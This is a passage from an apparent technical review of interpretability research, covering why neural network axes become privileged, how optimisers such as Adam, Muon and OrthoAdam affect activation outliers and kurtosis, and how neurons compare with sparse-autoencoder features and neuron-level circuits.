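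### Training towards or away from a set of axes

Results from Bird's autoencoders suggest that alignment with neurons may hurt performance. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in classifiers. They kept the usual architecture and added a term to the loss that either rewarded or penalised similarity between one layer's neurons and those of a reference network. They measured similarity with SoftMatch, which Khosla and Williams developed to compare networks neuron by neuron.

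Srivastava and colleagues trained 180 networks for 20 epochs each to classify CIFAR-10 images, using two convolutional architectures, AlexNet and MyrtleCNN. For each layer, they compared ten networks trained towards the reference with ten trained away from it. The networks trained towards it were more accurate in every case (p < 0.0001), and the gap was wider for deeper layers. They conclude that special axes help a network perform its task when its activation function isn't equivariant under rotation.

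Copying the reference network's activations could help for reasons unrelated to the axes, because the activations contain information about how to classify the images. SoftMatch also depends on the geometry of the whole layer, so a network that avoids the reference's neurons may also avoid useful distances and angles. A better control would reward similarity to a rotated copy of the reference, which has the same geometry but different axes. If that helped just as much, the benefit wouldn't come from the axes.

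### Specialised neurons where no activation function acts

Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, found special axes in the residual stream, the output of a transformer layer, in several image models. If the activation function were the only cause of these axes, they shouldn't appear there. Robinson and Bonner used each model's activations to predict one person's brain activity, recorded by fMRI while the person looked at photographs.

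Rotating a model's activations doesn't change how accurately they predict brain activity when the prediction uses every coordinate. Robinson and Bonner therefore refitted the prediction using only the coordinates with the largest weights. They did this for different fractions of the coordinates, in both the original activations and randomly rotated copies. If a few of the original coordinates predict brain activity better than the same number of rotated ones, the information useful for prediction is concentrated on the model's own axes.

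This happened in some vision transformers but not others. Among transformers with the same architecture, the effect was stronger in those trained to match images with captions, or to learn from unlabelled images, than in those trained on labelled images. The architecture alone therefore can't explain the result. Robinson and Bonner suggest that an optimiser that treats each weight separately, such as Adam, may be responsible. The training methods also differ in their data and objectives, so this comparison doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect.

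The coordinates may not have clear meanings. In some transformers, the model's axes did as well as the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. A few coordinates with very large values, like those that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found in the residual stream of a language model, could produce the same result. The study also used brain data from only one person, whom Robinson and Bonner describe as representative.

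These findings are compatible with Bird's results. Bird showed that an activation function can create special axes when other causes are absent, and Robinson and Bonner found special axes in a place where no activation function acts. Together, the studies suggest that an elementwise activation function is sufficient for special axes in some small networks but isn't necessary in general.

### An activation function designed for interpretable neurons

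Researchers at Anthropic had already tried to make neurons interpretable by changing the activation function of a language model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU, the usual function in a transformer's MLPs, with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

SoLU multiplies each of the layer's values by its softmax, a positive fraction that is larger for larger values. The fractions add up to 1, so a large value on one neuron shrinks the outputs of the others. For example, SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both inputs have length 4, but the feature on one neuron keeps nearly all its size, while the feature spread over four neurons loses three quarters of it. This should make training more likely to put features on single neurons.

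SoLU by itself made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The researchers expected this from superposition, because a model that can't share neurons between features can represent fewer features. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU recovered the performance in models of up to 50 billion parameters.

To measure interpretability, the researchers looked at 60 randomly chosen neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes on the texts that activated it most strongly, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations.

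| Model | Interpretable neurons, ordinary | Interpretable neurons, SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

One neuron in a one-layer model responded to text in base64, a code that represents data as strings of letters and digits, and made the model more likely to output more of it. In larger models, one early neuron responded to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans. The researchers had made almost no progress in understanding early MLP neurons in ordinary models. They don't know why the gain was smaller in the largest model, but suggest that its neurons may represent ideas too complex to recognise in two minutes.

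The LayerNorm complicates the result, because it can make a feature large again after SoLU has shrunk it. The softmax also divides every neuron's value by the same total, and LayerNorm cancels that division:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

The next layer therefore receives the same input as it would if each neuron computed x · exp(x) separately. But the researchers looked at the activations *before* the LayerNorm, where the division still affects them. The division makes a neuron's activation relatively stronger on texts where few other neurons are active, so it can change which texts rank highest. Some of the gain could come from this change in what the evaluators saw. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so the LayerNorm also seems to have contributed.

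Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to see while hiding others in small activations spread over many neurons. They later became less confident in their measure, because a neuron can seem monosemantic when only its strong activations are examined, as in the toy models with absolute values. SoLU may therefore have made neurons monosemantic only when they are strongly active. The experiment shows that an activation function can change how interpretable neurons appear, but it doesn't show that SoLU reduced superposition.

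### Allowing each neuron only a few connections

Limiting a network's connections is another way to make its axes special. Suppose each of two neurons passes its value to one neuron in the next layer, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we rotate the first layer by 45 degrees, the compensating weights are (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The network still computes the same linear map, and the squared weights still sum to 2, but it now needs four connections instead of two. Ordinary weight decay therefore penalises both versions equally, while a limit on the number of connections favours the first.

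Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each update by AdamW, a variant of Adam, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations at certain points in the network, allowing only about a quarter of them to be nonzero.

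The limit on nonzero weights applies to the matrices that read from and write to the residual stream, so it makes the stream's coordinate axes special even though no activation function acts there. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights also made the stream's activations sparser, as measured by kurtosis.

They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and other units, that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average activation and so carried no information about the input. At the same pretraining loss, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models. Removing only a circuit's units severely damaged performance on its task, so the model was using them.

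The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Each neuron in this circuit represents a property that is easy to name.

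Another circuit counts how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full sparse model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure is stronger evidence for an interpretation than finding a common theme in a neuron's strongest activations.

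However, the researchers chose the three circuits they studied in detail because those circuits seemed simple. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post about the same project, acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits. Some units in the string circuit also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data, and circuits for harder tasks still spread concepts over several units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested individual weights instead of selected circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be interpreted separately, far more than in Pythia-70m, a dense language model.

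Making a model of fixed size sparser simplifies its circuits but raises its loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights simplifies the circuits and lowers the loss. Since a wider model also has more neurons available to represent features, the benefits of sparse models may come partly from the extra neurons and not only from having fewer connections.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models of this kind to match the most capable dense ones.

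They therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed a coordinate in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results suggest that some properties that the sparse model represents on single axes also exist in the dense model, along directions that combine many coordinates.

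## Experiments that change the optimiser

A few coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have much larger values than the rest, even though no activation function acts on the stream. Tim Dettmers drew attention to these outliers while working on ways to run large language models at lower precision. According to Elhage and colleagues, he found that some coordinates reached values up to 20 times larger than any other.

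Outliers make a model hard to compress. Suppose we store each coordinate of a vector in four bits, as a whole number of steps between −7 and 7. If the largest coordinate is 1.4, each step is 0.2. If one coordinate is 28, each step has to be 4, and every coordinate between −2 and 2 becomes zero. Researchers who wanted models without outliers have therefore run many of the training experiments that provide evidence about where special axes come from.

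### Measuring outliers with kurtosis

Elhage and colleagues began with Dettmers's definition, which counts any value with magnitude above 6 as an outlier. They then switched to kurtosis to avoid choosing a threshold. To compute it for a single token, we subtract the mean from the coordinates of the token's vector, then divide the mean fourth power of the results by the square of their mean square.

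Kurtosis, the average fourth power of a vector's coordinates divided by the square of their average square, measures how the vector sits relative to the axes. The vectors (2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2) and (4, −4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) have the same length, so some rotation turns one into the other. Both have an average square of 4, but the average fourth power is 16 for the first and 64 for the second, so their kurtosis is 16/4² = 1 and 64/4² = 4, respectively. Kurtosis is highest when a single coordinate dominates, reaching roughly the number of coordinates, so wide models can reach higher values than narrow ones.

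If no axis is special, each feature should point in a random direction. We can generate such a direction by drawing every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and rescaling the vector, because rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of the coordinates. An activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength, and a sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. Its coordinates should therefore look like samples from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. The average kurtosis of n sampled coordinates is exactly 3(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 2.33 for n = 8 and 2.995 for n = 1,280.

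The activations in Elhage and colleagues' 200-million-parameter model had a kurtosis far above 3. When they applied a random rotation to the activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

A high kurtosis is good evidence of special axes, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that there are none. Elhage and colleagues point out that the coordinates would also look Gaussian if each axis carried one feature whose strength followed a Gaussian distribution. Sparse features can produce a kurtosis of exactly 3 too. The vector (2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0) has this value, as does any longer vector in which a third of the coordinates are nonzero and equal in size, with half of those negative. A layer with one feature on every axis could produce such vectors for every token.

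### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm, the obvious possible cause of the outliers in the architecture, with a rotation-equivariant version that has one learned scale for the whole vector instead of one per coordinate. The outliers remained. The new model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding as another cause. In a common 16-bit format, numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 are spaced 1 apart, so adding 0.3 to 1,500 gives 1,500. Keeping large and small features on separate coordinates would prevent the small ones from being lost this way. But rotating the trained model mixes large and small features in every coordinate, and doing so had barely changed its loss.

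Rounding might still have affected the gradients during training. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two new models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and undid it when it wrote back. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write had its own rotation. Neither change limits the functions a model can learn, because the neighbouring weights can absorb the rotations. Both models performed about as well as the original.

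| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's own coordinates | Kurtosis in the coordinates that the weights read |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Far above 3 | The same, because the coordinates are the same |
| Shared rotation | About 3 | About as high as in the original |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

In the shared-rotation model, the outliers moved to the weights' coordinates. Additions to the stream still happened in the stream's own coordinates, so rounding in them can't explain the outliers. The independent-rotations model shows that one layer alone has only a small effect. Large outliers appear when all the layers use the same coordinates, because their effects then add up.

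Adam was the strongest remaining influence that depends on the weights' coordinates, though Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that some other mechanism might also be involved.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It then moves the weight in proportion to m/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because Adam squares each number separately, its updates depend on the choice of axes. For example, squaring the entries of (1, 3) gives (1, 9), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (−5.66, 7.07). Rotating first gives (−1.41, 2.83), whose squares are (2, 8).

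Adding a second gradient, (1, −1), to the earlier example shows the effect over two training steps. To keep the arithmetic in the table simple, we weight both gradients equally and leave out ε, the step size and the minus sign in the update.

| | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates | Rotated result, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient | (1, 3) | (−1.41, 2.83) | (1, 3) |
| Second gradient | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | (1, −1) |
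| SGD with momentum: m | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1) |
| Average squares: v | (1, 5) | (2, 4) | – |
| Adam: m/√v | (1, 0.45) | (0, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) |

SGD with momentum takes the same step in both coordinate systems, but Adam doesn't. In the original coordinates, the first weight's two gradients agree and the second weight's conflict, so Adam moves the first more than twice as far. Adam's step size depends on agreement and conflict only along the coordinate axes. After the rotation, those axes are different directions, and the same two gradients move both weights equally.

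This doesn't explain why Adam would make a few coordinates so large. *From Attention to Activation* found that the largest weights in its trained models were those acting on the outlier coordinates, so Adam must have given these weights unusually large updates. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) found that lowering the learning rate or raising ε reduced outliers. When ε is much larger than √v, Adam divides every weight's update by nearly the same number and behaves like SGD with momentum. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ removed the extreme outliers from a seven-billion-parameter model, but the model learned much more slowly.

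### Which optimisers depend on the axes?

Singh gives a general test for pairs of weight matrices, U and V, that affect a model only through their product UVᵀ. As between two linear layers, rotating both by the same matrix Q leaves the product unchanged. The rotation turns the gradient for U from G into GQ. An optimiser with no memory of earlier steps is equivariant if its update Φ satisfies Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for every rotation Q. Singh shows, using an earlier mathematical result, that this happens exactly when

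Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G

for some matrix-valued function H. The matrix GGᵀ contains the dot products between the rows of the gradient, which rotation doesn't change. An equivariant optimiser may therefore rescale or mix whole rows, but it can't treat one column differently from another.

SGD passes the test because its H is a single number, the learning rate. Ignoring momentum, Muon uses H = (GGᵀ)^(−1/2). *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Adam adjusts the step separately for each weight, while Muon adjusts it for each singular direction of the gradient matrix. The matrix stretches these perpendicular directions by different amounts, and Muon makes the stretches equal. Adam fails at its first step, which keeps only the sign of each weight's gradient. Singh proves that a fixed function applied separately to each entry can pass only if it is linear.

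Singh then tested whether this difference affects what an optimiser learns, using nine optimisers to recover a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 (built from only three patterns) from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. At their best learning rates, all four equivariant optimisers recovered the matrix more accurately than the other five. There were exceptions at larger sizes. Shampoo, which is equivariant, did worse than Adam at four of the five sizes tested.

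Adam's recovery error was 0.57, compared with 0.20 for a version that divides every weight's update by the same number. Singh also tried a version that shares one number within each row of a factor. This version is equivariant but still treats rows differently, and its error was 0.46. Dependence on the axes therefore accounted for about 30 per cent of Adam's disadvantage, and giving different rows different step sizes accounted for the rest.

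A transformer's attention heads have the same symmetry. A head computes how strongly one token attends to another using a query matrix and a key matrix, which matter only through their product. Singh trained two copies of a small transformer on addition modulo 47, using the same data in the same order. The copies initially computed the same function, but their query and key matrices differed by a rotation. With SGD, the copies differed by no more than rounding errors would explain. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56 per cent. With Muon, they also drifted apart, but no more than two copies that started with a tiny random difference, so the drift came from numerical instability rather than from the axes.

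These results establish that the axes affect which solution Adam finds. But a different solution won't necessarily have outliers, so the residual stream has to be tested separately.

### Replacing Adam with SGD

Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a dataset of simple computer-generated children's stories. The excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 with SGD and momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the comparison was practical only because the model was small.

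*From Attention to Activation* found a similar difference in a model with 130 million parameters and a modified architecture. The average kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 5.0 with SGD and momentum, and 3.2 with plain SGD. RMSProp, which divides by the size of recent gradients but doesn't average the gradients themselves, gave 70.5. The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. The one with momentum predicted text slightly better than the Adam model, so poor training doesn't explain its low kurtosis.

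Replacing Adam with SGD changes the role of the axes, but it also removes the adjustment of step sizes, which caused most of the difference in Singh's matrix experiment. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that, in small transformers trained on a synthetic task, Adam made the first token's vector in the residual stream much longer than the others, and switching to SGD removed this effect. A vector's length is the same in every coordinate system, so Adam must also affect the stream in ways unrelated to special axes.

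### Rotating Adam's coordinates

OrthoAdam, the optimiser introduced in *From Attention to Activation*, is a closer test. It rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. It still adjusts step sizes, but along random directions instead of the weights' own axes.

In a GPT-2-style model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and a change to the attention mechanism together reduced the average kurtosis from 352 to 3.0 for tokens after the first, and from 1,657 to 3.1 for the first token. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, went from 13.4 to 13.3, so the outliers weren't necessary for the model to perform well.

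The change to attention matters because an ordinary attention head has to distribute a total weight of 1 among the tokens, even when none is relevant. Many heads then put most of that weight on the first token. The modified version allows the total to be less than 1, so a head can ignore every token. The next table shows the results of combining different optimisers, attention mechanisms and types of normalisation in models with 130 million parameters.

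| Optimiser | Learned scales in normalisation | Attention | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate (LayerNorm) | Ordinary | 264 | 26.9 |
| Adam | One per coordinate (LayerNorm) | Modified | 245 | 26.5 |
| Adam | One for the whole vector | Modified | 140 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate (LayerNorm) | Modified | 188 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate (RMSNorm) | Modified | 381 | 26.7 |
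| OrthoAdam | One for the whole vector | Ordinary | 323 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | One for the whole vector | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam removed the outliers only in combination with both other changes. With LayerNorm it reduced the kurtosis from 245 to 188, and with RMSNorm the kurtosis was higher than in any of the Adam runs in the table. Both kinds of normalisation learn a separate scale for each coordinate, which also singles out the axes, so replacing Adam removes only one source of the preference for them. Elhage and colleagues had earlier removed LayerNorm's dependence on the axes but kept Adam.

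The effect of the attention mechanism depends on the token and the architecture. In longer runs of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, OrthoAdam alone reduced the kurtosis from 142 to 20 for tokens after the first, but left it at 446 for the first token. In a Llama-2-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone barely changed the kurtosis for the first token or for later ones. Rotating Adam's coordinates is therefore not always enough to reduce kurtosis, even when normalisation treats every coordinate alike.

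*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* found that some rotations make Adam less efficient, which seems to conflict with OrthoAdam's small effect on perplexity. Rotating all of a model's weights together slowed training by 16 per cent for GPT-2 and 96 per cent for an image transformer. Rotating each layer separately did less harm. Rotating only among the weights that lead into the same neuron did no harm, and suitably chosen rotations improved training. OrthoAdam rotates each weight matrix separately, which may be one reason it does less harm. Training can benefit from some of Adam's coordinates without benefiting from outliers in the stream.

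### Why normalisation matters even without special axes

He and colleagues also ran Adam in rotated coordinates, but they chose the rotations from the gradients and updated them during training, as the optimiser SOAP does. They used a different version of kurtosis, which first computes each coordinate's typical size over many inputs and then compares the coordinates. It equals 1, not 3, when all coordinates have the same typical size. In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, switching from Adam to SOAP reduced this measure from 43.6 to 5.1 and slightly improved the model's predictions.

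Removing normalisation was just as effective at preventing extreme outliers. He et al. designed a transformer block that does not normalise the residual stream but still trains with Adam and performs as well as ordinary blocks. At seven billion parameters, a model built from these blocks had a peak kurtosis below 10, while an ordinary model's exceeded 600. Adam's dependence on the axes therefore wasn't enough by itself to produce extreme outliers.

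Normalisation can contribute to high kurtosis without singling out any axis. Of the ordinary blocks that He and colleagues compared, the one with the highest kurtosis used fully equivariant normalisation with no learned scales. They suggest that normalisation interacts with optimisers like Adam to produce the extreme outliers in large language models.

An identity in the same work shows what the interaction might involve. Suppose n inputs produce vectors with d coordinates, scaled so that the average squared activation is 1. Then

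n²d × kurtosis + C = S,

where S is the sum of the squared dot products between all pairs of input vectors, including each vector with itself. C measures how strongly different coordinates vary together, and is the sum of the squares of Σ xᵢxⱼ over every ordered pair of different coordinates i and j, with the inner sum running over the inputs. S is large when the layer gives different inputs similar vectors. Rotation doesn't change S, but it can move some of the total between the kurtosis and C.

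For example, suppose every input produces the vector (1.41, 0). The kurtosis by this measure is 2, the maximum for two coordinates, and C is zero. If we rotate the vectors to (1, 1), the kurtosis falls to 1 and C rises to 1. The inputs are equally similar to each other in both cases, but only (1.41, 0) has an outlier coordinate.

He and colleagues found that the layers with the most extreme outliers also gave different inputs the most similar vectors. In one layer of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, average similarity peaked above 0.8 and kurtosis above 1,000 at around the same point in training. The relationship depended on whether the optimiser adjusted each weight separately. One reading is that the architecture and the task make the vectors similar, while Adam determines whether that similarity is concentrated in a few coordinates or spread across many.

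Dropout limited outliers in He and colleagues' 125-million-parameter model. When they removed it, the kurtosis rose from 25.6 to 46.7. We might have expected the kurtosis to fall, because dropout can create special axes in toy models.

### Training larger models with Muon

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of whether Muon prevents special axes in the residual stream. For *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, they trained six versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each.

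Muon users often keep Adam for the token embeddings, which are the starting vectors of the residual stream. Park and colleagues did this in most of their runs, because applying Muon to the embeddings slowed training by another 6 per cent. To keep outliers in the embeddings from spreading, they added a learned matrix that mixes the coordinates before the vectors enter the stream, and another before the output. After training, both matrices can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

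| Optimiser for most weights | Optimiser for embeddings | Learned scales in normalisation | Mixing matrices | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,819 |
| Muon | Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,575 |
| Muon | Muon | One per coordinate | No | 361 |
| Muon | Adam | One per coordinate | Yes | 703 |
| Muon | Adam | One for the whole vector | No | 67 |
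| Muon | Adam | One for the whole vector | Yes | 0.04 |

Switching most of the weights to Muon made little difference while Adam still trained the embeddings. Using Muon for the embeddings too reduced the excess kurtosis by about 80 per cent, to 361, which is still far from zero. As with OrthoAdam, the outliers disappeared only after normalisation no longer scaled each coordinate separately.

None of the six runs combined Adam with both architectural changes, so the table doesn't show how much of the final result depended on Muon. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) also notes that the optimiser's effect has to be separated from the architecture's. In the OrthoAdam experiments, Adam produced a kurtosis of 140 even with one of the changes, a single scale for the whole vector. Those models didn't have the other change, mixing matrices, which might have reduced the kurtosis further.

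Park and colleagues then trained the final design on one trillion tokens, and the outliers didn't return. After compression to four bits, the model averaged 35.7 per cent on ten standard tests, compared with 26.5 per cent for a model trained with Adam. Its attention heads still concentrated on the first tokens. In the GPT-2 experiments, the modified attention had removed this concentration but left large outliers in later tokens. Each can therefore occur without the other, though they often appear together.

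However, an equivariant optimiser doesn't guarantee small outliers. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained language models with six optimisers and divided the largest coordinate of each activation vector by the median one. Muon produced the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest, above even AdamW, although both Muon and Shampoo are equivariant by Singh's test.

The architecture and where the ratio was measured may explain part of this result. The models used RMSNorm, which usually has a scale for each coordinate. Vlassis and colleagues also measured the ratio just before the output layer, where He and colleagues found similar kurtosis in ordinary models and in those designed to prevent outliers. But neither explains why Shampoo did worse than AdamW in the same architecture. Higher learning rates increased the ratio with every optimiser, so differences between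 the optimisers' best learning rates could also contribute.

Muon also changes what a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that SGD learns features one after another, starting with the strongest, while Muon learns them all at the same rate. Models trained with these optimisers might differ because of the order in which they learn features, even though neither optimiser depends on the axes.

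Switching optimisers late in training may have less effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Muon gave only slightly lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks. This fits the earlier guess that SGD would leave existing special axes in place.

### Large coordinates are not necessarily features

These experiments measure the size of coordinates, and a large coordinate needn't represent anything. *From Attention to Activation* suggests that outlier coordinates are a by-product of the optimiser and don't correspond to meaningful features, because the same coordinates are large whatever the input. If a coordinate equals 50 for every token, it raises the kurtosis of every vector but can't be used to distinguish tokens.

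Some outliers do seem to vary, though. He et al. report qualitatively the same kurtosis results after centring the activations, which should remove any constant offset. But variation alone doesn't make a coordinate interpretable, since it could reflect a token's position or a mixture of many properties.

*S2D* (2026) takes the intermediate view that the directions a network's weights amplify most strongly carry meaning, but that their extreme size is mostly a product of the optimiser. As evidence that the extreme values are unnecessary, it cites the finding that rotation removes outliers without loss of performance. Ashkboos and colleagues showed the same thing at a much larger scale. Llama-2-70B kept 99 per cent of its performance on tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for after they rotated it and compressed it to four bits.

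But rotation doesn't remove anything from the stream. If a vector has a value of 50 on one axis of a 1,280-dimensional stream, a typical rotation spreads it across all the axes, with about 1.4 on each. The component still has length 50, and the rotated weights can still read it. These results show that the component doesn't need to lie along an axis, but they don't show that the model could do without it. Testing that would require removing the component or replacing it with its average, then measuring what the model can no longer do.

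When SGD or OrthoAdam brings the kurtosis down to 3, features may still line up with the stream's axes. Kurtosis mostly reflects the largest coordinates, so features of ordinary size could line up with the axes and leave it at 3, as in the example where a third of the coordinates are active. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions) align with the outlier coordinates of their Adam-trained model, but they leave a proper test to future work. Running the same test on their SGD model would show whether changing the optimiser moves the features as well as the outliers.

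## Are neurons more meaningful than other directions?

Researchers can test whether neurons carry meaning by scoring them against other directions in the same layer of a trained network. Studies since 2013 have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they measured different things and compared neurons with different alternatives.

### An early disagreement about image classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated individual units in image classifiers, then did the same for random directions in a layer's activation space. The images in each set seemed to have something in common, so the researchers concluded that random directions were as interpretable as single units. They judged the similarity by eye and didn't calculate a score.

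Bau and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had labelled regions with concepts such as objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the regions labelled for each concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two covered. A unit that scored above 0.04 counted as a detector for that concept. Rotating a layer at random removed many of the detectors, although the rotated layer held the same information.

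The two methods can disagree about the same direction. Suppose a set of images contains 1,000 red patches and 1,000 round ones, with no patch both red and round. The strengths in each group are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A neuron that tracks only redness has its 500 strongest responses to half of all the red patches, so its score for redness is 0.5. The direction (0.8, 0.6), which mixes redness with roundness, has its 500 strongest responses to about 357 red patches and 143 round ones, so its score is 357/1,143, or 0.31. But its 250 strongest responses are all to red patches, because round patches can't produce a response above 6. Someone who looked only at those 250 would think the mixed direction was as selective for red as the neuron.

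A random direction in a layer with hundreds of neurons mixes far more than two properties, so its strongest responses would rarely be this tidy. But people easily find a theme in a handful of pictures, and it is hard to tell whether one theme is looser than another without a score. *Network Dissection* has limits too, since it can detect only the concepts on its list, and a small drop in overlap can stop a direction from counting as a detector because the cut-off is fixed. It is still the stronger evidence, because it applied the same rule to the neurons and to their rotated copies. It doesn't show whether a set of directions chosen more carefully than at random would do better than the neurons.

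### Neurons against learned directions

Neurons in language models scored poorly on the first large tests of interpretability. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, but these captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent.

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn their own directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. A human rater scored each neuron and learned feature from 0 to 14 on how well a hypothesis could explain its activations. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any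 hypothesis. The median learned feature scored 12.

This comparison gave the learned features some advantages besides better directions. The SAE the researchers studied most closely had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron, so each could cover a narrower topic. Each feature also has a threshold that removes weak responses, because the SAE takes a dot product with the feature's direction, adds a constant that is almost always negative, and applies a ReLU. A neuron might look cleaner too if we ignored its weak activations.

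*autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* tested the second possibility by removing the constant that sets the learned features' threshold. The features still scored significantly better than neurons or random directions, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole gap. The post also scored principal components. The first 30 or so of 2,048 tended to be highly interpretable, but the rest did not noticeably outperform the neurons.

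High scores may also be weak evidence of what a network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of many sizes and on transformers whose weights had been randomised in several ways. In many settings, the SAEs for the trained and random networks scored similarly on how well a language model could explain their features and how accurately they reconstructed the activations.

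A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because its activations still depend on the text. Each token starts with its own vector, and random layers tend to keep different vectors apart. An SAE could therefore learn a direction that responds to the word "Tuesday". Any explainer would describe that direction correctly, even though the network does nothing useful with it. The paper recommends routinely including random networks as a baseline and measuring how abstract the features are. The same caution applies to neurons that respond to single words.

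### Tracing one behaviour to about 100 neurons

A stronger test is whether a few units control something the network does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran this test on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They paired sentence openings that have plural and singular subjects, such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". Some pairs also had a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to choose the units and 40 new pairs to test them.

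They scored each circuit by how strongly the model preferred the correct verb to the wrong one. To test whether the circuit was sufficient, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation. *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's original preference that survives. To test whether the circuit was necessary, they fixed the units inside it instead. *Completeness* is the share that survives this second test, so despite its name, it is best when close to 0. Suppose the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit fixed, 3.8 with only the units outside the circuit fixed, and 0.2 with only the units inside it fixed. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

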